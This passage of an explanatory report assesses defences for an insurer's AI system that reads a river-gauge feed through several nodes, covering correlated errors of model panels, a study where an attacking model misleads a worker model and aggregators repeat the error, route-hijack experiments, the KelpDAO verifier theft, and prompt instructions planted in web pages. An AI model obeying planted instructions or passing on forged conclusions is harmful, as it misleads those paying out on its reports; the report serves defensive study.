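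Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what this does to the value of a vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

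independent votes. With φ = 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 votes, and seven such models on the insurer's nodes would be worth about 2.1. Adding more models barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Many of the sentence pairs also divided the human judges, so models would probably do better on a plainly worded bulletin.

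Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they do so separately with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The researchers estimated the models' judgements from their internal activity. In one version of the test, ρ was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, using different families lowers the joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate within one family would lower it to 2.0%. The measured benefit of mixing families was also small, 8.9% against 9.8%, and it reversed when the researchers used another method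 to read the models' activity.

Running the same model on all seven nodes doesn't solve the problem either. Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and found that a model's agreement with itself was only a weak sign that its answer was right.

Voting works better when models that are wrong can give different wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested four models from different developers on 30 competition mathematics problems. Choosing the answer the models agreed on gave the right result 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the most common of twelve answers from one model. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 14.3% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test. A decision to pay or not has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

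A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that selecting models for diversity reduced wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. No vote can help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that this happened on 12.7% of a set of graduate science questions that required written answers.

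The insurer would probably do better to have its best model read the agreed bulletin and use one or two others to check its reading. If they disagree with the best model, a person should read the bulletin before the insurer pays.

### A misled worker and five aggregators

In many AI systems, a model reads other models' conclusions and writes the final answer. In November 2026, Wang and Mannby tested what happens when one of those conclusions is false (*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, 2026).

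1. A worker model answers a question about a short fictional passage, such as who designed a treaty. The passage names two people, and one of them is the right answer.
2. An attacking model tries to mislead the worker into choosing the other person.
3. The worker reports its conclusion to an aggregator, a model that gives the final answer. The aggregator receives neither the passage nor the attacker's messages.

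With an honest worker, the five aggregators tested made no errors in 780 trials. When the worker was attacked, they were wrong between 94.7% and 98.0% of the time. They included strong models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, yet they repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 trials in which the attacker had fooled the worker. When the researchers also gave them the retrieved source, they again made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were still misled.

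Each aggregator had only one report and nothing to check it against, so a careful person in its place would probably have made the same mistake. Wang and Mannby also attribute the failure to missing evidence rather than poor judgement. They did not test an aggregator that received several reports, most of them honest.

Another of their experiments shows that a summary can omit the signs of a forgery. They planted forged records in some files and had Claude Opus 5 answer questions from them. The forgeries lacked a reference line that every genuine record had, and they were dated earlier than the records they claimed to correct. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it noticed the problem in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported to Opus 5, only 96 of its 180 reports mentioned the problem, and Opus 5 accepted the false claim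 75 times. Reading the files directly does not always prevent this error, though. Another strong model did so and accepted a different kind of forgery in 172 of 180 trials.

The insurer's nodes should therefore return the bulletin itself, not just a summary or a vote to pay. The source that helped the five aggregators was genuine, but a node that received a forged bulletin would return forged evidence for its false conclusion. The system must still compare each bulletin with the other nodes' copies before any model relies on it.

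If the full texts vary too much to compare, each node could send its conclusion with the exact sentence that supports it. The system could check whether at least five nodes had received that sentence. In a small test by Wang and Mannby, adding a verifier that required the weaker model to quote the original record cut errors from 15 in 40 trials to 3. A sceptical verifier, told only that the files might be unreliable, cut them to 1, but the difference between the two verifiers is too small to show which method is better.

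## How much protection has been measured

The best evidence of how well the method works comes from certificate authorities, which face nearly the same problem as the insurer. They look for a random code on the applicant's web server or in its DNS records. They can't rely on an encrypted connection, because a domain applying for its first certificate can't yet prove its identity.

The result is also easy to score because the attacker either gets a certificate or doesn't. Researchers can attack the checks without harming anyone by registering a domain, placing it on a block of addresses they control, and hijacking that block from elsewhere on the internet.

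### Sixty-two real hijacks at Let's Encrypt

In *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues attacked the system that Let's Encrypt introduced in 2020. It checked each domain from a main data centre and three remote nodes, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt. The main data centre and at least two of the remote nodes had to find the code.

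The researchers used PEERING, a platform that lets academics announce routes on the real internet from several sites. Each attack had four steps:

1. A victim server at one site announced a block of addresses that included the address of the researchers' domain.
2. An attacking server at another site announced the same block.
3. The attacking server requested a certificate for the domain from Let's Encrypt.
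4. The researchers recorded which of the two servers each node's request had reached.

In one attack, the victim was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the attacker at Northeastern University. Let's Encrypt's requests from its main data centre and from Frankfurt went to the attacker, but its requests from Oregon and Ohio reached the real server, so it refused the certificate. It would have issued one if it had checked only from its main data centre.

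The researchers tried attacks with 62 combinations of victim, attacker and site. The main data centre alone would have stopped 48% of these attacks. Let's Encrypt's two-of-three rule stopped 67%, and requiring all three remote nodes to agree would have stopped 94%, or 58 of the 62.

The two-of-three rule did so much worse because two of the remote nodes were in the United States, and an attacker who captured both could ignore the one in Frankfurt. The American nodes also tended to use similar routes. When the researchers traced routes to about 197,000 real domains, the Ohio and Oregon nodes reached 39% of them through the same series of networks, while Frankfurt shared its route with either American node for only about 30%. However, the stricter rule also rejects more honest applicants.

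Sixty-two attacks between a few sites is a small sample, and one well-connected site can shift the percentages noticeably. Two of the four attacks that defeated all the nodes came from one site in Amsterdam, which had far more connections than any other. The benefit also varied between victims. The Wisconsin server withstood one of six attackers when only the main data centre checked it, and five of six when the remote nodes checked it too.

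### Simulating attacks on a million domains

Hijacking other people's domains would be unethical, so researchers simulate the attacks on a map of the internet's networks. They usually report a domain's resilience, which is the share of possible attackers who could not get a certificate for it by announcing its address block. A median resilience of 90% means half the domains withstand at least 90% of the attackers.

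Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues also simulated attacks by 1,000 randomly chosen networks. The remote nodes raised median resilience from 62% to 94%. The most vulnerable tenth of domains had a resilience of 10% or less without the remote nodes and 59% or less with them.

Cimaszewski and colleagues made the simulation more realistic in 2023 by including the domains' name servers, which an attacker can hijack instead of the web server. They took about 1.35 million domains from Let's Encrypt's records and looked up every server involved in finding each one. Including name servers gave attackers about five times as many address blocks to choose from and lowered the median resilience of Let's Encrypt's system from 94.6% to 75.6%. With only one node, resilience fell from 83% to 42%.

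Signed route records, which many networks already had, raised the figure for Let's Encrypt back to 88.6%. The researchers then compared 11,110 combinations of nodes and rules. The table shows the best result for some of the possible changes.

| Change to Let's Encrypt's three remote nodes | Median resilience |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.6% |
| One more node at the same cloud company | 93.2% |
| Two more at the same company | 94.6% |
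| Five more at the same company | 97.0% |
| Two more at other companies | 97.5% |
| No more nodes, but all must agree | 96.5% |
| Two more at other companies, and all must agree | 99.3% |

Adding two nodes at other cloud companies helped slightly more than adding five at the same company. Requiring all existing nodes to agree helped nearly as much and needed no new machines.

### The rules that certificate authorities must follow

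The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, discussed these simulations before it made several nodes compulsory. Its rules have become stricter in stages, as the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set out:

| Starting date | Minimum number of remote nodes |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2, but the authority may ignore their disagreement |
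| 15 September 2025 | 2, and the authority must refuse if too many disagree |
| 15 March 2026 | 3, with agreeing nodes in at least two world regions |
| 15 June 2026 | 4, with the same regional rule |
| 15 December 2026 | 5, with the same regional rule |

In early December 2026, the minimum is still four. The version the CA/Browser Forum (2026) published in September still raises it to five on 15 December, and the certificate authority SwissSign has given its customers the same schedule.

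The remote nodes confirm the result from a main node. One remote node may disagree if there are two to five of them, and two may disagree if there are six or more. The nodes must be at least 500 km apart, as must their resolvers, and no node may reuse another's stored DNS answers. Each region is the area served by one of the five registries that distribute internet addresses. An attacker who captures nodes only in Europe will fail, no matter how many nodes the authority has there.

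The rules leave several gaps. An authority may host all its nodes with one cloud company. It may retry a failed check immediately and without limit, although it can't count agreement from an earlier attempt. The rules recommend, but do not require, that nodes use networks that discard routes with invalid signed records.

### Nearly 1,500 hijacks against 106 nodes

In *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested how well sets of nodes that met these rules would work against real hijacks, using a system they built called MarcoPolo. They placed 106 nodes in cloud data centres, with 27 at Amazon, 39 at Microsoft and 40 at Google. The victims and attackers were servers at 32 sites of Vultr, a hosting company that lets its customers announce address blocks.

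In April and May 2025, MarcoPolo carried out nearly 1,500 hijacks as follows:

1. It chose one Vultr site as the victim and another as the attacker.
2. Both sites announced the same address block at the same time.
3. It waited five minutes for the routes to spread.
4. Every node requested a file from the victim's domain.
5. The two servers recorded which nodes' requests had reached them.

Let's Encrypt's and Cloudflare's own nodes also took part. The researchers used Let's Encrypt's test system and stopped each request before it produced a certificate.

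With these records, the researchers could calculate how any set of the 106 nodes would have performed under any rule, without another hijack. They defined the resilience of a victim site v as

R(v) = 1 − S/A,

where A is the number of attacking sites and S is the number that could get a false certificate for v. Each victim faced 31 attackers, so if four of them could succeed, its resilience was 1 − 4/31, or 87%. The score for a set of nodes is the median of R(v) over all 32 victims.

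The table shows the best set the researchers found for each cloud company, without protection from signed route records. Each cell gives the median, then the average.

| Nodes | Remote nodes that may disagree | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 52% / 50% | 53% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 5 remote | 1 | 100% / 77% | 97% / 80% | 89% / 65% |
| 6 remote | 2 | 97% / 71% | 87% / 72% | 87% / 65% |
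| Main + 5 remote | 1 | 100% / 83% | 100% / 87% | 92% / 68% |
| Main + 6 remote | 2 | 100% / 82% | 97% / 85% | 90% / 67% |

The best single node had a median resilience of 53%, while the best sets of nodes that met the long-term rules had at least 87%. Adding a main node that always had to agree raised that minimum to 90%. Let's Encrypt used a main node and four remote nodes, allowed one remote node to disagree, and had a median of 82%. Cloudflare required all eight of its nodes to agree and had a median of 97%.

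The figures for Let's Encrypt and Cloudflare are probably more reliable than those for the sets in the table. The researchers picked those sets because they did best against these particular hijacks, so the sets would probably do somewhat worse against new attackers. Small differences also mean little, because one attacker out of 31 changes a victim's resilience by about three percentage points.

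The averages are much lower than the medians because some victims remained easy to attack. The best Google set with a main node and six remote ones had a median of 90% but an average of 67%. This matters to an insurer that depends on one river gauge, because its gauge could be one of the vulnerable ones.

Adding a sixth remote node never improved the results and usually made them worse. The rules let an authority with six nodes allow two to disagree instead of one, which helps attackers more than the extra node hinders them. An authority can avoid this by allowing only one of the six to disagree.

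The averages also show that real nodes are far from independent. Attackers captured a single node about half the time. If eight nodes behaved independently, an attacker would capture all of them once in 256 attempts, or 0.4% of the time. Against Cloudflare's eight nodes, attackers succeeded about 16% of the time on average. Multiplying the nodes' separate probabilities would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 40, although eight nodes still did far better than one.

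With a resilience of 87%, a determined attacker may still succeed more than 13% of the time, because someone who can announce routes from several places will choose one of the four places from which the attack works.

### Why simulated and real results differ

Let's Encrypt's system looks much safer in some tests than in others. The first row of the table below gives the share of attacks stopped, and the others give median resilience. None of the rows includes signed route records.

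| Test | One node | Let's Encrypt's nodes at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 62 real hijacks | 48% | 67% |
| First simulation | 62% | 94% |
| 2023 simulation, web servers only | 83% | 95% |
| 2023 simulation, web and name servers | 42% | 76% |
| MarcoPolo, real hijacks | 53% at best | 82% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attackers. The simulations drew theirs at random from all the networks on the internet, many of which are small and poorly connected, while the real attacks came from better-connected places. When Cimaszewski and colleagues repeated their simulation with 13 networks known for repeated hijacking, median resilience fell to 69% for Let's Encrypt's nodes and 39% for a single node, much closer to the figures from the real hijacks.

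MarcoPolo also had every site play both victim and attacker, so a single node that selected one of two sites would protect the victim about half the time on average, wherever the node was.

The simulated map of the internet is another source of error, because researchers have to infer the commercial agreements between networks that largely determine the routes. Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues cite a study in which simulated paths deviated from the real ones 80% of the time. It is especially hard to predict how a cloud company will send traffic out of its own network. Cimaszewski and colleagues had found that pairs of Microsoft data centres shared an average of 78% of their neighbouring networks, compared with 34% for Amazon. This suggested that Microsoft's routes would be the least varied, yet its nodes had the highest medians in the real hijacks.

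Experiments with real hijacks have their own biases. All of MarcoPolo's victims and attackers used one hosting company and the large carriers it had chosen. They also announced their routes at the same time, whereas in an actual attack the victim's route is already in place. Some routers prefer the older of two otherwise equal routes, which would give the victim a slight advantage that MarcoPolo left out.

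The real hijacks are the better guide for the insurer, because anyone forging a river level for money would probably look for a well-connected network to do it from.

### Where to put the nodes

Placing each node in a different part of the world gives the best protection if all the nodes must agree. Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues found that grouping the nodes protects better if some are allowed to disagree.

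Suppose there are six nodes, two of which may disagree, and that a hijack that captures one node usually captures the others in its region. With two nodes in each of three regions, an attacker can ignore one region and capture the required four nodes in the other two. With three nodes in each of two regions, capturing a whole region gives the attacker only three, so the attacker must also capture at least one node in the other region. In general, if Y nodes may disagree, each region should have at least Y + 1 nodes, because an attacker can ignore any region with fewer.

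The best sets in the MarcoPolo data followed this pattern. Depending on the cloud company, 64% to 89% of the top sets with a main node and six remote nodes had three remote nodes in each of two regions and the main node in a third. The 2023 simulations had produced a similar result. Let's Encrypt allowed one node to disagree and had only one node in Europe, in Frankfurt. The best place for another Amazon node was Stockholm, where it could back up the Frankfurt node.

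The insurer could copy this arrangement by putting three nodes in each of two regions and the seventh in a third, and accepting an answer only if the seventh is among the five that agree. An attacker would then need to feed forged data to nodes in all three regions. But the insurer would get no answers while the seventh node was offline.

The choice of cloud company also matters, because some companies keep traffic on their own network for as long as possible, a practice called cold-potato routing. Google does this by default for its own certificate authority, to make connections faster and more reliable. But traffic from nodes on different continents may then leave Google's network at the same place and follow the same false route. Amazon generally passes traffic to other networks sooner, and to a wider variety of them.

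This is probably why Google's nodes had the lowest resilience in most of the comparisons. A well-chosen set of Google nodes still reached a median resilience of 90% or more with a main node, so the insurer could still use Google, but it would have to choose node locations more carefully and might need more of them. After the researchers reported their results, Google's certificate authority adjusted its own nodes.

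### What signed route records add

Operators can combine better node placement with signed route records, part of a system called RPKI. An attacker can still get past the records by listing the victim's network as the route's origin, but this makes the route one step longer. Networks tend to prefer shorter routes, so the hijack reaches fewer nodes.

MarcoPolo simulated the effect of signed records by adding a step to the attacker's route. In May 2025, about 56% of address blocks had such records. Accounting for them raised Let's Encrypt's median resilience from 82% to 92%, and Cloudflare's from 97% to 98%. If every block had a record, the median would be 100% for every set the researchers evaluated.

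Records work best when combined with several nodes. In the 2023 simulations, which included name servers, records for every block would have given Let's Encrypt's nodes a median resilience of 99.6%, compared with 89.2% for a single node. The insurer can't create a record for the gauge's addresses, but it can ask the gauge's operator to have one made.

### Hijacks that fool every node

All of these results assume that the attacker announces an address block of the same size as the victim's. If the attacker announces a smaller block, the more specific route usually diverts queries from every node to the attacker, regardless of the nodes' number or location.

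Researchers leave out attacks that use a more specific route because other limits and defenses apply to them. Most networks ignore routes for address blocks smaller than a /24, so an attacker can't use this method against a server whose block is already a /24. For servers in larger blocks, signed records can block such routes, and monitoring services easily detect a new route that appears across the internet.

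These defences did not prevent the August 2026 attack on Virtualizor. Monitoring would have had to raise an alert, and somebody would have had to respond, within the 33 minutes the attacker took to get a certificate.

In data that Cimaszewski and colleagues collected in 2022, only 29% of domains were safe from more-specific hijacks at both their web servers and their name servers. They estimated this could rise to 62% if more networks checked signed records and owners stopped permitting smaller address blocks than they used.

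Before adding an eighth node, the insurer should therefore check whether the gauge's server and name servers are in /24 blocks or have strict signed records. If neither is true, an attacker could defeat eight nodes as easily as seven.

### What applies to an AI data feed

A route hijack works the same way whether a node fetches a certificate code or a river level, so the findings about regions, cloud companies and signed records should also apply to the insurer's nodes. The closest match in the MarcoPolo data to the insurer's five-of-seven rule is a set of six nodes of which two may disagree. The best such sets had medians of 87% to 97% and averages of 65% to 72%. A seventh node would probably improve these figures slightly, since an attacker would have to capture five nodes instead of four.

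The figures apply less directly to the insurer. They understate its protection if its nodes check the gauge's certificate properly, because a hijacker must then also obtain a false certificate. Nodes that accept any certificate, as the insurer's faulty software does, have no more protection than a certificate authority.

An attacker who wants a false certificate can choose when to request it and use it long after the hijack has ended, but one who wants to forge a river level has to be diverting traffic when the nodes send their queries. This may not be hard if the gauge publishes on a fixed schedule, and the August route was active on and off for 33 hours.

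Certificate authorities also have an easier comparison to make, because they look for a random code they chose themselves, which a node either finds or doesn't. None of these tests measured a system that takes the median of slightly different numbers.

DNS attacks are the largest gap in the evidence. MarcoPolo's hijacks diverted only traffic to the web server. The 2023 simulations included hijacks of routes to name servers and allowed for an attacker who could steer nodes to a chosen server, as in the 2021 attack on Let's Encrypt, but they left out cache poisoning and faults in resolver software. On its own, including name servers cut the simulated resilience of Let's Encrypt's nodes by 19 percentage points before accounting for signed records, so MarcoPolo's figures would probably also be lower if its hijacks had also targeted those routes.

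A direct test on an AI system's data feed would be fairly cheap. The entire MarcoPolo experiment cost an estimated $732.49 in cloud and hosting fees, and its code is public. A team with its own address block could host a copy of a river gauge's interface there, hijack the block from other sites, and count how often the AI system made a false payment.

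## When honest sources are silenced

An attacker who can't deceive enough nodes to win a vote can try to stop the honest ones from replying. If the system counts only the replies it receives, a few false ones may win the vote.

The clearest example is the theft of about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, on 18 April 2026. The program that failed did the same job as the insurer's, combining replies from several machines before it approved a payment, although the case involved no AI system.

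### How the bridge came to release the money

A bridge is a service that moves tokens between two blockchains, often by locking tokens on one chain and releasing the same number on the other. Because one blockchain can't read another's records, a verifier has to confirm that the tokens were locked before the bridge releases any. The verifier is a service that looks up the event on the first chain and signs a statement that it is genuine.

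KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, and its bridge used LayerZero's messaging system. Each LayerZero customer decides which verifiers to use and how many must sign. KelpDAO's bridge needed only one signature, from a verifier that LayerZero ran.

That verifier queried several servers for the records of the other chain, Unichain. LayerZero ran some of the servers, and outside companies ran the rest. Unichain corresponds to the gauge in the river example, the servers to the nodes, and the verifier to the system that combines their replies.

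LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), published in May, and the company's earlier statement give the following sequence:

1. An intruder took control of two of LayerZero's own servers, in two different regions. The security companies that investigated attribute the attack to North Korea.
2. The two servers sent false replies to the verifier and true replies to everyone else.
3. The attacker flooded the outside servers with traffic so that the verifier could not get replies from them.
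4. The verifier fell back on the two false servers. They reported a transfer on Unichain that had never happened, and the verifier signed.
5. At 17:35 UTC the bridge released 116,500 rsETH on Ethereum.

KelpDAO blocked further activity within the hour, according to the security company OpenZeppelin, but the tokens had already gone. The thief had deposited 89,567 of them with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed $190 million against them.

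LayerZero's verifier uses a group of signing machines, which makes a single stolen key less useful. This didn't help because nobody stole the signing keys, and the machines relied on the same false data.

### What the verifier's rule must have been

LayerZero's report gives neither the number of servers the verifier queried nor the number that had to agree, though its account narrows down the possibilities. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, describes the two captured servers as "a quorum" of those the verifier relied on, but adds that the attacker also had to silence the others to forge a message.

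The honest servers could block a false statement only by replying and disagreeing with it. The attacker needed the flood to silence them because two matching replies were not always enough for the verifier to sign. The verifier could still sign during the flood because it did not always need an outside server to agree.

LayerZero calls the mechanism "failover logic", which means switching to backup machines when the usual ones stop working. This suits a website, where any working copy can serve the page, but in a security check it lets an attacker choose which machines are used by disabling the others. In its May report, LayerZero lists a required quorum of independent servers among the changes it made after the theft, which suggests that the verifier had no fixed quorum before.

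Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, propose a scale for rating how bridges get their data. A system with "failover, no quorum, silent fallback" scores 2 out of 5. The top score requires at least three providers, a quorum on the content of their replies, and a verifier that fails closed. In seven of the 72 bridge hacks they catalogue, attackers fed a verifier a forged event. Losses from these seven totalled $318 million, but the KelpDAO hack accounts for more than nine tenths of that sum, so the total is little indication of how often such attacks happen.

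### Counting configured or responding servers

Suppose a verifier uses five servers, two of which are false. The table compares two rules as the attacker silences the honest servers. One rule accepts any value supported by a majority of the replies received, and the other always requires three matching replies from the five configured servers.

| Honest servers silenced | Replies received | Majority of replies received | Fixed three-of-five rule |
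|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 true, 2 false | true value | true value |
| 1 | 2 true, 2 false | no answer | no answer |
| 2 | 1 true, 2 false | false value | no answer |
| 3 | 2 false | false value | no answer |

With three servers silenced, the two remaining replies agree and count as unanimous under the first rule, though silencing two servers would have been enough for the attacker to satisfy it.

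More generally, let n be the number of configured servers, d the number of false ones and s the number of honest ones the attacker silences. If a value needs a share q of the replies received, the false value wins when

d / (n − s) ≥ q.

Under a fixed rule, a false value is accepted when d ≥ k. This condition doesn't depend on s, the number of silenced servers, so silencing honest servers can't help anyone get one accepted.

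A programmer could easily introduce this fault into the insurer's system by treating "five of seven" as five sevenths of the replies that arrive. An attacker who had deceived three nodes could then silence three of the four honest ones. Three of the four remaining replies would give 6.9 m, and because 75% exceeds the required 71%, the insurer would pay.

A median has the same weakness. An attacker needs four false replies out of seven to control it, but only three if the system accepts a median of any five replies. Requiring replies from five of the seven configured nodes to be close to the median prevents this.

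By default, the software described in eRPC's *Consensus* queries up to five servers and requires two to agree. It does not count servers that fail to answer, and if only one valid reply arrives, it accepts that reply. An attacker who controlled one server and silenced the other four could therefore decide the answer, despite the requirement that two agree.

An attacker may only need to slow the honest servers down. After eRPC receives the first reply that contains data, it gives the other servers some time to respond, based on their usual speed and capped at one second by default. Then it decides using the replies it has.

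Operators can change these settings. eRPC's *DVN-ready preset (LayerZero)*, a ready-made configuration written with the KelpDAO theft in mind, requires matching replies from all three of its servers. It returns an error if the replies differ or too few servers reply. However, a request can skip the comparison if it carries a particular instruction, so an operator also has to control who can send such requests.

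Another eRPC setting requires the winning group to include a minimum number of servers of a certain kind. Both false servers in the KelpDAO case belonged to LayerZero, so requiring at least one outside server to agree would have prevented the theft.

### Why the monitoring missed it

The two false servers varied their replies according to the network address that sent the query, a hostile form of cloaking. LayerZero's monitoring tools queried them from other addresses and got true replies, while the verifier got false ones. More monitoring of this kind would not have helped, because a test query shows only what a server sends to the address the query came from.

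Comparing the replies the verifier received with those other observers received would have exposed the forgery. Only the verifier had a record of a 116,500 rsETH transfer on Unichain. Honest servers can disagree about very recent transfers when one is a few seconds behind, but the verifier was supposed to wait until a transfer was settled. Such a large difference in a settled record would have been hard to explain innocently.

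The comparison has to happen before the verifier signs, and it has to use the exact reply the verifier received, since a fresh query from another machine may get a different one. LayerZero's *Gasolina Implementation Guide*, its current instructions for verifier operators, recommends continuously checking signed statements against events on the original chain. A check after signing could stop a second theft, but the first would probably already be over. In May, LayerZero was still developing an alert that would compare its verifier's data with other observers' data.

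The insurer's nodes should likewise keep the raw reply to each live query. A separate machine that the source has no reason to associate with the nodes could request the same reading. If that machine received 4.1 m while the nodes reported 6.9 m, the system should withhold the payment.

The flood was a warning. LayerZero's report says the flood began at 16:30 UTC, 65 minutes before the theft, but the traffic graphs in the company's April statement show it running from 17:20 to 18:40 UTC, which would have left only 15 minutes. Even that would have been long enough for an automatic rule to stop the verifier from signing after it lost its outside servers.

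### Who was to blame for the single verifier

In its April statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for relying on one verifier against LayerZero's express recommendation to use several. It said that its own system had "functioned exactly as intended". The May report adds that KelpDAO had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one.

KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's own documented default. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, KelpDAO said the two teams had been in contact since January 2024 and LayerZero had never specifically advised it to change this setting. KelpDAO also pointed out that the deceived verifier was LayerZero's. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports that KelpDAO later alleged LayerZero had approved the setup.

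There is evidence for both accounts. The developer Artem K, known as banteg, reviewed LayerZero's public code and found that its quick-start example used a single verifier on five major blockchains. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that KelpDAO also cited an analysis showing that 47% of about 2,665 active LayerZero applications had the same setup. But OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers. Unchained reports that banteg could not prove which setup KelpDAO had originally used, so this evidence doesn't settle whether KelpDAO kept a default or weakened a safer setting.

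On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communication and wrote that it "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. The company had not checked what its verifier was protecting.

The argument over the single verifier has drawn attention away from the fallback. LayerZero's May report lists two layers that failed, and assigns the number of verifiers to the customer and the protection of the verifier's data to the verifier's operator. Correcting either would probably have stopped the theft. A second verifier using different servers would not have signed, and a fixed quorum that the two false servers could not meet would have stopped the first verifier from signing.

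Outsiders could have found only one of these faults before the attack. Ahmadvand and colleagues confirmed from earlier blockchain records that the bridge needed just one verifier. Blockchain records don't show how a verifier chooses its servers, so customers have to get that information from the operator.

LayerZero has since changed both layers. Its verifier no longer signs when it is the only one a customer requires, and it now needs agreement from independent servers run by different providers in different places. The company also began moving its default settings to five required verifiers, or three where no more are available. KelpDAO moved its bridge to Chainlink.

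### The price of failing closed

LayerZero's operator guidance now tells verifiers to require matching replies from at least three independent providers and to refuse to sign without them. LayerZero also tells operators to treat every server as a primary one, because a server kept only as a backup contributes nothing to the quorum.

This prevents forced fallback, but it gives an attacker an easier way to disrupt the system. An attacker can block the insurer's five-of-seven rule by flooding three nodes until they stop responding, without breaking into any of them. Under LayerZero's new default of five required verifiers, silencing any one of them stops a transfer. The guide's sample configuration requires all three data providers to match, so a single outage blocks it too.

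A blocked request can also delay later ones. LayerZero doesn't deliver a message until every earlier one on the same path has been verified or skipped. If a required verifier refuses to sign one, the later messages wait until somebody skips or unblocks it.

For a bridge, this is usually a good trade, since a delayed transfer can still go through later but stolen tokens may never come back. The same is true of most insurance payments. The traffic flood lasted 80 minutes by the timing in LayerZero's April statement, and a claim for flood damage can wait that long. The insurer's system should keep retrying and alert a person if the outage continues. If staff lowered k to match the nodes that still work so that payments could resume, they would recreate the verifier's fault by hand. The guide recommends that no operator be able to change the list of providers alone, and the same precaution makes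 sense for k.

Doing nothing when the nodes fail to agree can be dangerous. Suppose an AI system closes a floodgate when the river passes 6.0 m. An attacker who silenced three of its seven nodes could keep the gate open while the water rose. The designers could have the gate close in that case, but then the attacker could close it at will. They have to decide in advance which mistake does less harm, and should preferably give a person on site a way to check the river without the network.

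Keeping the nodes' addresses secret makes them harder to flood. Banteg found that LayerZero's reference setup left open a public address that revealed which servers a verifier used, and the guide now includes instructions for operators to block public access to such addresses. But attackers can still learn the addresses by other means, and LayerZero says its intruder obtained the list of servers.

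Some operators stopped their services voluntarily after the theft. Aave and several other services paused their bridges. In *Containing our LayerZero DVN in response to the KelpDAO incident*, Schmitt describes how the payments company Brale switched off its own verifier the day after the theft because it consisted of a single node. Schmitt reports in a follow-up that the verifier stayed off for about a week. This had little effect on the company because the verifier was barely in use. Switching off a verifier that many customers required would have held up all their transfers.

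A limit on payments reduces the damage if a forgery still gets through. Ahmadvand and colleagues model a bridge that lets $1 million leave at once, refills that allowance at $1 million a day, and shuts down an hour after an attack begins. The most a thief could take is

$1,000,000 + $1,000,000 × 1/24 ≈ $1.04 million,

compared with the $292 million that KelpDAO lost. The shutdown would have achieved little by itself, since the tokens left in a single release. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't raise the limit and that somebody notices within an hour. The insurer could set a similar daily limit on automatic flood payments and have a person approve anything above it, although a real flood would then produce a queue of honest claims.

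## When the source itself is false

No rule for combining replies can expose manipulation of the source itself. If somebody tampers with the river gauge, all seven of the insurer's nodes report the same 6.9 m, and even an alarm set to go off at any difference between nodes isn't triggered. The Internet Computer's documentation makes the basic assumption that the queried server is honest, because otherwise it "can provide any response".

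An attacker can falsify a source by breaking into the gauge operator's web server and changing the stored level. An attacker who steals the operator's login at its registrar, the company that manages its domain registration, can leave the server untouched, point the domain at another machine and get a valid certificate for the domain, as the attackers did in the registry hijacks of September 2026.

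An attacker can also tamper with the instrument instead of the computers, for example by lifting a gauge's float by hand. Similarly, in a market with little trading, a few large purchases can double the price of a token, and the buyer can then borrow against the inflated value. Every node still reports the price correctly, because the trades really took place.

If a language model reads the page, the attacker can put instructions to the model in the text. The nodes will agree on those instructions if every visitor receives them. Nearly all the sites where PARALLAX found such phrases served them to every visitor. Reducing each reply to a number removes the instructions, but a prose bulletin has to reach the model as text.

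### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

The prediction market Polymarket takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Until April 2026, it settled these bets with readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport.

At about 7 p.m. on 6 April, the sensor's reading jumped to 22°C, after averaging 18°C that afternoon, and then fell back. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. On 15 April the sensor reached 22°C again, four degrees more than the day before. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 that day from a $119 bet. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

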